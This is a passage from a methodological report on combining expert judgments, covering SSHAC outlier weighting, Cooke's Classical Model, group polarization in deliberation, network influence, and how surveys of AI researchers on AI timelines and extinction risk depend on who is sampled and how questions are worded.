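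This aim gives the integrator a way to handle an outlier. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) defines an outlier as an expert whose view is far from everyone else's and who can't support it with data or reasoning that the others accept. It describes a seismicity expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that opinion a weight of one fifth. But if even the outlier agrees that only one seismicity expert in a hundred would share it, the integrator can reduce the weight to one hundredth without deciding who is right.

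In the example of five ground-motion experts, giving the fifth a weight of one hundredth lowers the mean from about 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000. Half of that lower probability still comes from the fifth expert. Reducing an outlier's weight limits its effect on the mean but doesn't make the mean a robust statistic.

Budnitz and colleagues expect to need unequal weights only rarely. They consider equal weights appropriate if the experts are equally credible, depend on shared information to the same degree and fairly represent the field. The discussions are supposed to create those conditions by giving everyone the same data and exposing them to the same arguments. Budnitz and colleagues also advise integrators not to bother reducing an expert's weight if this would barely change the answer. In practice, low outliers will mostly keep their full weight, since they hardly affect a mean. Reducing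 weights will therefore tend to lower the estimated hazard, even if each reduction is reasonable.

Nobody can observe the distribution the integrator is estimating. The committee's informed community is hypothetical, because most of its members have never seen the panel's data or taken part in its discussions. A survey of seismologists would not show what they would believe if they had. The procedure also can't correct an error that the whole field shares. It is designed to represent the state of scientific opinion, so a lone dissenter who turns out to be right will still have received a weight of one hundredth.

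The National Research Council judged the careful choice of experts and skilful discussion to be the report's most important message. Regulators adopted the procedure, and *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) reviews experience from real applications. Adoption shows that regulators find the procedure workable, but it is not evidence that the resulting estimates are accurate. Establishing accuracy would take a very long time because such shaking is so rare.

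### Cooke's Classical Model

AEG, an association of engineering geologists, objected that both the Livermore and the EPRI studies had treated every expert's opinion as equally accurate. Roger Cooke, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, developed the Classical Model, which tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well.

*Expert Judgement in Risk and Decision Analysis* (Hanea, Nane and colleagues, 2021) sets out Cooke's four principles. Reviewers must be able to reproduce the results from published data, the experts' assessments must be tested empirically, the scoring must encourage honest answers, and nobody may judge an expert before seeing the results. Dropping Expert 5 because of their hazard estimates would be hard to reconcile with the last principle.

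The experts answer target questions, which are the ones the study is about, and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will learn soon. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins, and the true value should fall into them with probabilities *p* of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value in the lowest bin, nine in each of the middle bins and one in the highest.

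The calibration score measures how far the actual shares, *s*, depart from those probabilities. The analyst first calculates

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

which is zero if the shares match exactly. For N questions, the analyst then compares 2N × I(s, p) with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability of a value at least that large, or roughly how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly by luck. It runs from 0 to 1.

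An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores precision. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers all the experts' answers and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score compares the expert's distribution with an even spread over that range. If *r* is the share of the range that each bin covers, the score for one question is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the four bins, and the analyst averages these scores over the questions. An expert's narrower ranges score higher, whether or not they contain the true value.

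An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff, such as 0.05, get a weight of zero. The pooled distribution is the weighted mean of the experts' distributions.

Suppose three experts answer 20 calibration questions. On one question, the extended range runs from 0 to 120. Expert A gives percentiles of 20, 50 and 95, B gives 10, 30 and 55, and C gives 90, 100 and 110. Their information scores on that question are 0.21, 0.65 and 1.36. For simplicity, suppose each expert's average score over all 20 questions equals their score on this one.

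| Expert | True values in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| C | 6, 4, 5, 5 | 0.00001 | 1.36 | 0.00002 | 0 |

C is the most precise of the three, but 11 of the 20 true values fell outside C's ranges, when only about two should have. Calibration scores vary by factors of thousands, while information scores usually vary much less, so precision cannot make up for overconfidence as severe as C's.

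Now suppose the target question is about the damage from an accident, and the experts' distributions give probabilities of 2%, 6% and 40% that the damage exceeds some critical level. Equal weighting gives 16%, most of it from C. The Classical Model gives 3%. The result of the 1997 committee's approach would depend on how many people in the field think like each expert. If one in a hundred agrees with C and the rest divide evenly between A and B, the result is 4.4%.

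The two remedies give similar answers here because C is both unusual and badly calibrated. If A and C swapped calibration records, the Classical Model would give 38%, while the committee's weights would still give 4.4%. The choice between them therefore depends on whether a regulator would trust a dissenter with a good record over a majority without one.

### Does performance weighting predict better?

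A good expert's weight depends partly on luck. A perfectly calibrated expert is about as likely to get a calibration score near 0.1 as one near 0.9, because the score measures how unusual a result is. Expert B may be as well calibrated as A but have had bad luck, which would happen about one time in ten. B would still get less than a third of A's weight.

Early comparisons favoured performance weighting, but they tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. A fair test is out of sample, using questions that played no part in setting the weights. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights from the others and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about one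 time in five.

Cooke replied that removing single questions is unfair to performance weighting. If an expert misses a question badly, removing it improves that expert's record, so the expert gets more weight in the prediction for that same question. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, instead set weights from 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies, a result that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand times.

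That is strong evidence of an advantage on the measure they used, which multiplies calibration by information. The advantage came mostly from precision, because the performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores on the test questions were only about three quarters as high. A company choosing between investments may want that precision, but a safety regulator may prefer a wider range that contains the truth more often. Performance weighting also uses the same measure to choose its weights, so a critic could fairly ask for a test on a different one.

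Some experts are better than their colleagues at stating their uncertainty, so the differences between their scores are not just luck. If they were, weighting experts by score would only add noise. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke tested this in a chapter of the book that Hanea and colleagues edited. They randomly shuffled the answers within each panel, creating artificial panels in which nobody could be consistently better than anyone else. Performance varied more among members of the real panels than among members of the shuffled ones. However, 10 or 20 questions may not be enough to identify the better experts.

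### What the remedies need, and what AI risk drivers lack

A Level 4 study needs an integrator with enough standing to manage disagreements between leading experts, and usually a team of two or three people to cover the science, the modelling and the elicitation. Budnitz and colleagues allow several months between workshops for the experts to run their models and respond to criticism. A Level 4 study also needs a field whose boundaries people roughly agree on, such as seismology. For a risk driver like competition between AI developers, the informed community might include engineers, economists, company executives and government officials, but nobody has settled how many of each to include.

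The committee's method for handling outliers works for a panel with one eccentric member. It is much less useful for the panel of 12 described earlier, in which six people said 0.1% and six said 20%. Neither group is an outlier, and the integrator would have to estimate what share of the expert community each group represents, without any agreement on who belongs to that community. Two integrators who know different experts could reach very different answers in good faith.

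The Classical Model avoids this problem because it doesn't require an estimate of how common a view is. It does require calibration questions, commonly ten or more, that resemble the target questions and have checkable answers. Earthquake researchers can ask about the shaking recorded in past earthquakes. But an AI panel might have to estimate the probability that a leading developer would halve its safety testing if a rival were about to overtake it with a far more capable system, and there is no stock of past cases from which to write similar questions.

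An organiser could ask about related quantities, such as the number of weeks between two companies' next releases, or the number of safety incidents a company will report by a certain date. The answers would show whether members' ranges are too narrow, but not who understands how executives behave under pressure that no executive has yet faced. People also disagree about whether accuracy on short-run questions predicts accuracy on long-run risks. Questions about the past have the further problem that members may already know the answers or can easily look them up.

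The choice of questions can also bring back the influence of panel composition. Engineers might do best on questions about benchmark scores, and officials on questions about how long legislation takes. An organiser who writes 15 questions of one kind and five of the other has partly decided which profession will dominate the result, although the weights will look objective. Publishing the weights under several mixes of questions would be one safeguard.

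Experts' accuracy is even harder to test on rare events. Suppose one expert thinks that events of a certain kind each have a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, and another thinks 1%. If an organiser tracks 100 independent events of that kind for a year and none happens, the first expert looks better, but there was a 37% chance of that result even if the second expert was right. Percentile questions don't solve this, because an organiser can learn very little from 20 questions about 5th and 95th percentiles about how accurately an expert judges a one-in-a-thousand chance.

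Both remedies also work only with the people who agreed to take part. The Classical Model's weights always add up to one, so if everyone on a panel is overconfident, it still gives more weight to the least overconfident members. But the committee's integrator can look for missing views in the literature and invite someone to defend them. For AI risk drivers, that search is probably the most useful part of either remedy at present, because it doesn't require past cases or an agreed count of who believes what.

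## What discussion does to groups that already lean one way

The earthquake committee wanted its experts to hear one another's arguments before giving their final estimates. This works best when the experts disagree at the start. When they mostly agree, discussion can push them further in the direction they already lean, an effect called group polarization. An AI workshop that recruits through one professional network could therefore end with a more extreme probability than its members held beforehand.

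### Boulder and Colorado Springs

In 2005, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie ran an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado, which they describe in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). The participants came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in ten groups of about six people, with each group drawn from only one city. Everyone gave their opinions anonymously before and after the discussions.

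The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions also became more alike within the like-minded groups. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie stress in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010) that both changes appeared even in the anonymous answers, where someone who had only pretended to agree to avoid an argument could have gone back to their old opinion.

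A panel's probability would be especially misleading if discussion both shifted the mean and narrowed the spread of answers. Suppose six people put a risk at 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, for a mean of 15%. After a discussion they answer 18%, 20%, 20%, 22%, 25% and 27%, for a mean of 22%. Readers who treat the spread as a measure of uncertainty will conclude that the risk is higher and that the experts are surer of it, even if nobody brought new evidence.

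The Colorado experiment was small. Its 63 participants were split into ten groups, and members of a group influence one another, so the results are closer to ten independent observations than to 63. No group mixed liberals with conservatives, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift came from the groups being like-minded.

A much larger experiment allows that comparison. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could prepare people for a political discussion. The researchers put 1,173 Americans into 391 online groups of three, and each group discussed one policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7, and extremity was the distance from the midpoint, on a scale of 0 to 3. In the 88 groups with no opposing views, average extremity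 rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during the discussion. In the 303 groups with both supporters and opponents, it went from 1.92 to 1.96, a change that could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues wanted a supporter and an opponent in every group, but on two of the three policies they had recruited too few people on one side, so people were not assigned to one-sided groups at random. Most of the one-sided groups discussed ending federal funding for public broadcasting, and that topic itself might have encouraged extreme answers. After adjusting for topic, starting opinions and demographics, they still found a difference of 0.23 points between one-sided and mixed groups. They made this comparison after the experiment was over, so it supports the Colorado result but is not a clean test of it.

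### Arguments and comparison

Psychologists have two main explanations for polarization. One is that a like-minded group has a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose six panel members each know three reasons to think a risk is high, mostly different from one another's, and all know the same single reason to think it is low. After the discussion, each may have heard a dozen arguments for a high risk and only one for a low risk. The group would then move toward a higher estimate even if every member weighed every argument sensibly.

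The other explanation is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group and want its approval. Someone who thinks of themselves as unusually worried about AI may find that everyone else in the group is just as worried. To remain one of the more worried members, they have to raise their estimate. This can happen without anyone giving an argument, as long as people know where the others stand.

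The two explanations call for different precautions. If the problem is a one-sided pool of arguments, an organiser should find someone to make the missing ones or include them in the background material. If the problem is that participants compare themselves with one another, hiding who said what would help more.

In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied over 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 members in total. The juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the median award their members had favoured before deliberating. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that it is easier to argue persuasively for a higher award than for a lower one. Discussion can therefore shift numbers as well as opinions, and the shift may depend on the subject as well as on the members. On an AI panel, "we can't rule it out" might be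 similarly hard to answer, though nobody seems to have tested that.

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) cites a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard. People conformed to others' answers whether or not they could see one another, but they did so significantly less when they were anonymous.

Transcripts of real discussions provide some evidence against the first explanation, that groups polarize only because members hear unfamiliar arguments. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to code 6,232 statements from 116 online discussion groups at American colleges. The more support a group's members expressed for a proposal, the more the group's average opinion moved towards it, even among people who said nothing about that proposal. The link was stronger when speakers backed their points with examples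 or anecdotes, but the researchers found no sign that new ideas strengthened it, as the first explanation would predict. The study can't establish cause, though, because the participants had also read briefing papers, which may have changed their minds before anyone spoke.

### Deliberative polls

Some organised discussions hardly polarize participants. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers recruit a random sample of the public and randomly assign its members to small groups. Everyone receives a briefing that sets out the arguments on each side. Participants alternate between moderated discussions and sessions in which they question a panel of experts. They fill in a private questionnaire before and after, and nobody asks them to vote or reach a consensus.

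Twenty-one of these polls, mostly in Britain and the United States, produced 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. Discussion did not consistently polarize the groups. Their average opinion moved towards the nearer extreme in 45% of cases, and the average shift was slightly towards the middle. Individual opinions changed a good deal, so this was not because people kept their original views.

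In the best-known recent example, "America in One Room", more than 500 Americans met in Dallas for four days in September 2019. According to Political Science Now's *Partisan polarization is alive and well but is it insurmountable*, participants held less extreme preferences after discussing more than 40 policy proposals. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that people ultimately went back to their old views.

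A before-and-after comparison can also overstate the effect of discussion. Goyal and colleagues studied a 2023 deliberative poll on generative AI, run with Meta, that had a randomly chosen control group. The 1,094 people in the control group answered the same questions twice without any briefing or discussion, and their answers still converged on nearly every question. The median fall in variance (a measure of spread) was 5.8% in the control group and 9.3% among the 1,529 people who deliberated. Without the control group, the whole 9.3% fall would have looked like an effect of deliberation.

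The same researchers found a different pattern in a 2022 poll about virtual reality. Variance rose on 28 of 71 questions among people who deliberated, but on only two among the controls, so even balanced discussion can leave people further apart on some issues. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarization, about half of which found that polarization increased and about half that it decreased. That split is about what one would expect if the effect depends on who takes part and how they talk, since the studies differ in both.

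An organiser of an AI panel can copy most of the format, including the balanced briefing, the moderator and the private answers. The random sample is much harder to copy because there is no agreed list of AI risk experts to draw from. Assigning members to groups at random also does little to balance a lopsided panel. If 80% of the members are worried about AI and the rest are sceptics, about half of groups of three will contain no sceptic, compared with about 7% of groups of 12. This favours larger groups when one side is scarce, but they give each person less time to speak, and a lone sceptic among 11 worried people may keep quiet.

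### When one person has most of the influence

Panels can also exchange numbers without discussing them. Becker describes an experiment of this kind, first published in 2017 with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online, asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food, and paid them for accurate final answers. In networks of 40, participants made an independent estimate, then twice saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one central person had far more than anyone else. A control group revised its answers without seeing anybody else's.

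Becker models each revision as a weighted average:

new estimate = a × own estimate + (1 − a) × average estimate of neighbours

Here *a* is the weight that a person puts on their own answer. If everyone in a connected network keeps revising this way, they eventually agree. The formula implies that each person's influence on the final answer is proportional to their number of connections divided by (1 − *a*), so well-connected people and stubborn people count for more.

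The effect can be large, even when the members and their first answers stay the same. Suppose the 12 panelists described earlier, six at 0.1% and six at 20%, are all equally stubborn. If everyone sees everyone else's answers, they converge on the mean of 10.1%. If instead one famous researcher sees all the answers and the other 11 see only the researcher's, the researcher has half of the total influence. The panel then converges on 14.6% if the researcher started at 20%, and on 5.5% if the researcher started at 0.1%.

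The experiment's results fit this model. Group estimates became more accurate in the networks where everyone had equal connections. In the centralised networks, they were as likely to get worse as to get better, depending on whether the central person's answer moved the group towards the truth. According to Becker, the equal networks improved because people with more accurate first answers tended to stick to them, which gave those answers extra weight.

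Convergence alone would not have helped or harmed the group's average. Becker uses an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of the estimates

Suppose the true value is 10 and two people answer 4 and 12. Their average is 8, which has a squared error of 4. This equals the average of their individual squared errors, 20, minus the variance of their answers, 16. If they then move to 7 and 9, the average individual squared error falls to 5 and the variance falls to 1, so the squared error of their average is still 4. By this measure, the narrowing of opinion in Colorado would be harmless, but the movement of the average could make an estimate worse.

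In 2019, Becker, Centola and a colleague ran a harder test, using politically charged factual questions and networks of only Republicans or only Democrats. Inverse reports that 2,240 people took part. As in the earlier experiment, they saw their peers' average answer and revised their own. Both parties' estimates became more accurate, and the gap between the parties shrank, although nobody had seen an answer from the other party.

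That looks like the opposite of the Colorado result, but the tasks were very different. The network participants estimated facts and exchanged only numbers, while the Colorado participants discussed what the country ought to do. A panel on AI catastrophe falls in between. It answers a factual question, but nobody can check or reward its accuracy, and the most stubborn members may be those with a public position to defend rather than those with the best estimates. An anonymous exchange of numbers is probably safer than an open meeting dominated by one senior figure, but it may not improve the answer.

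*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, a reanalysis of four datasets covering 2,885 people, concludes that whether centralising influence helps depends on how the first estimates are distributed, so equal influence is not always best. An organiser who doesn't know the true value will find it hard to tell in advance whether centralising influence would help a particular panel.

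### A Harvard audience before and after a talk on AI extinction

Kestin and Soares (2026) measured this kind of shift for AI risk in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey of the audience at a Harvard University book event in March 2026. The book was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

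Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89.

The audience was already worried before the event. Its mean estimate was 50.5%, using the midpoint of each range, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After the event, the mean was 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. People also became more confident in their answers.

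| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The pattern in the table fits the first explanation of polarization, because new arguments should move people most. That explanation would also fit the fact that experienced forecasters barely changed their AI forecasts in four months of debate. But newcomers may have held their first opinions less firmly, which would make them easier to sway by any means, including the group's mood.

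The result for experts is weak because it rests on ten people who chose the label "expert" for themselves. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but only two of the ten changed their answers. Even if experts were exactly as likely to move up as the people who knew "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would.

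Without a control group, the study can't show how much of the rise came from the arguments. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour, though the survey was anonymous. Others may have changed their answers because they had already thought about the question once. Also, 40 of the 129 people who took the first survey could not be matched to a second one. If the people Soares failed to persuade were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the reported rise is too large. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two authors, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study.

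A better design would invite people to an evening on AI and randomly assign them to hear Soares, a sceptic or a lecture on an unrelated topic. The unrelated lecture would show how much answers change when people are simply asked twice. The sceptic's lecture would show whether audiences move towards the view of whichever speaker they hear. If they do, the probability an AI workshop reports could depend on who gave the opening talk.

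Even if the arguments did cause a shift, it would not necessarily be an error. People who learn something relevant should change their minds, and a group can have good reason to end up more extreme than any of its members was at the start. Suppose three people begin with odds of 1 to 9 on some event, or 10%. Before they meet, each finds a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds, which raises each estimate to 25%. When they share what they know, the odds should triple three times, to 27 to 9, or 75%. This would look like severe polarization to an observer who saw only the numbers.

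If all three had read the same report, they should have stayed at 25%. An organiser can't tell from the estimates alone whether members relied on the same evidence, but could ask each member to write down their main evidence along with their first private estimate. If all three cite the same report and the panel still jumps to 75%, it has probably made a mistake.

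## Surveys of AI researchers: who is sampled, who answers and how the question is put

Survey participants don't meet, so discussion can't change their answers. The result can still depend on whom the organisers ask, who replies and how the question is worded. Organisers can test the effect of wording well by giving different versions of a question to random parts of one sample. The evidence on selection is weaker, because organisers can't randomly assign people to be AI researchers or to reply.

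### Four groups with one questionnaire

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom gave the same short questionnaire to four groups (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The groups were people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities instead of skill at one task, or AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field.

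Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Assuming that such a machine would exist, they then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
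|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

The choice of group made little difference to the median dates, which are at most ten years apart, but the AGI group's probability of catastrophe was four times that of the Greek researchers.

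Müller and Bostrom describe the difference over catastrophe as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. The labels fit badly, because they also report that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. Both of the more worried groups, however, had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, so they knew who was asking, which probably helped the response rate. The philosophy group's 18% is consistent with many of its members' doubts about claims of easy progress in AI. Respondents had to assume that the machine existed, and someone can doubt that it will ever be built while thinking it would be dangerous.

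Uneven response rates also raised the overall mean, which was 18%. The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the replies. Weighting each group by its number of invitations would lower the mean to about 12%. That figure isn't the field's true average either, because the numbers invited, including 250 Greek researchers and 111 people from AGI conferences, were arbitrary.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. To find out whether other sceptics were missing, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three of them then answered. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but so few answers could hardly have shown a difference. The comparison also covered only the dates, although the groups surveyed had differed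 much more over catastrophe.

Some sceptics replied but were left out of the averages. Twenty-eight people said there would never be a 90% chance of such a machine, and the published median of 2075 excludes them. Counting their answers as later than any date would have made the median later.

### Sampling from publication records

The research group AI Impacts ran larger surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes how the group sampled published authors. In 2022 the group invited a random half of the previous year's authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) took part. In 2023 it invited every author it could reach from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) took part.

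A list of authors is more transparent than an organiser's own choice of experts, because anyone can check who was eligible. But it still reflects a view of who counts as an expert. Economists and officials who study AI are mostly absent, as are company researchers who don't publish.

Within this population, widening the sample made little difference. Authors from the two original conferences and authors from the four added venues gave dates for high-level machine intelligence that were about three months apart. Grace and colleagues defined the term more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 13-year drop probably reflects a change of opinion, since the new venues explain almost none of it and OpenAI released ChatGPT between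 the last two surveys.

The region where respondents had studied made more difference. In all three surveys, people with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In 2023, the Asian-educated respondents expected it 11 years sooner than the other respondents. Their median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was 10%, compared with 5% for respondents educated in North America or Europe.

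Whether researchers educated in Asia appear more worried than others depends on which question is used. When Grace and colleagues asked everyone to divide 100% among five outcomes, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every region, and Asian-educated respondents gave a higher median to an extremely good one (15% against 10%). The survey can't establish the cause of any regional difference, because the regions may also differ in age, field of research and current employer.

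### One population, several wordings

Grace and colleagues asked all the questions about dates in two formats and assigned each respondent to one at random. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that the milestone would arrive within certain numbers of years, which were 10, 20 and 40 for high-level machine intelligence.

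People who named the years for given probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The two formats should give the same result, because someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years can say so in either one. The organisers had found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

The difference between the formats may partly reflect how analysts estimate dates that respondents didn't give. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 40. The fitted curve then supplies a date for a 50% chance, somewhere beyond 40 years, that the respondent never named. In the other format, respondents have to name that date themselves. The years offered in the question may also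 anchor people's answers.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation.

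The two questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that seems very hard to automate could easily lead respondents to give a later date for all occupations. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

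They also estimated timelines less directly, by asking people how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years from the question about tasks and 93 years from the question about occupations. Wording changed the timeline estimates by 17 to 69 years, while the largest difference between groups of respondents was about 11 years.

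### Extinction questions

The 2023 survey contained four questions about disaster. Every participant estimated the chance that the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, and also received one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What respondents estimated | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
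| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Machine intelligence has an extremely bad long-run impact, such as extinction | 5% | 38% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet its median probability was twice as high. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and a few different answers can move the median from one to the other. Here, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% for extinction from loss of control, compared with 47% for extinction from AI by any route. That difference was enough to double the median and could easily be due to chance.

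Identical medians can hide differences in the answers. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Kestin and Soares note that the mean for the general extinction question in 2023 was 16.2%. That is nearly twice the 9% for an extremely bad outcome, which is the broader category and should be at least as likely. Respondents who have to divide 100% among five outcomes must leave room for the good ones, while those asked only about extinction don't have to think about them.

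The question format also matters when comparing surveys. The most cited authors whom Müller and Bostrom asked gave a mean of 8%, also by dividing 100% among five outcomes. Comparing this with the 16.2% from the general extinction question suggests that concern doubled in a decade, but the 9% from the similar five-outcome question suggests that little changed.

The difference between researchers and a self-selected audience is larger. Kestin and Soares adapted the general extinction question for their Harvard audience, whose median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The audience's mean was only about three times the researchers'. Much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend, but Kestin and Soares also changed the wording and the response format and asked more than two years later, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

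### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Question format had a much larger effect in an experiment on the public, which Karger and colleagues ran at the Forecasting Research Institute alongside a forecasting tournament in 2022. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Others, who saw the odds of some very unlikely events and answered in odds, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Grace and colleagues describe this 750,000-fold difference as nearly six orders of magnitude.

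Both formats influence the answers. Few people asked for a percentage will write 0.00001%, and someone who has just read a list of tiny odds may assume that the odds of extinction are similarly small. Because the examples and the response format changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It does show that many people had no stable probability in mind, and that their answers depended in good part on how the question was asked.

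Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the same effect may occur among AI researchers, but suggest that the researchers' knowledge of AI and training in mathematics would reduce it. That seems reasonable, though an effect could shrink a thousandfold and still change a probability by a factor of 750. They also point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities, which would be surprising if 5% were just a careless way of saying "almost never", though people may think a lot about AI risks because they are already worried.

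A survey of researchers could test this directly by giving randomly chosen groups of respondents the odds format, with or without examples. Some workshops instead use a four-step question that asks for a low value, a high value, a best guess and the respondent's confidence in the range. This records more of the respondent's uncertainty, but the question's designer still has to choose a scale.

### Are worried researchers likelier to answer?

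With a response rate of 15%, a small difference in willingness to reply could matter. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which is why the median was 5%. If researchers who held that view replied 17.5% of the time and everyone else 12.5%, the field would be split almost evenly, and any larger difference would put its true median below 5%.

Grace and colleagues took several steps to prevent this. They sent repeated reminders and paid respondents $50, after payment substantially raised the response rate in a pilot. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people who thought extinction was a silly subject had less reason to decline. But it also named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, from which a curious recipient could have learned more.

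About 95% of respondents finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. If all of them had given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, the share giving it at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 49%. That is an extreme assumption, especially since many of them probably left before seeing any mention of extinction.

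The organisers also looked up public information on 589 people who had not replied and 369 who had. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These gaps seem to have had little effect on the results. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability of extinction, and highly cited researchers were about as likely as everyone else to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. More replies from Asia would probably have made the survey's predicted dates slightly earlier and its risk estimates slightly higher.

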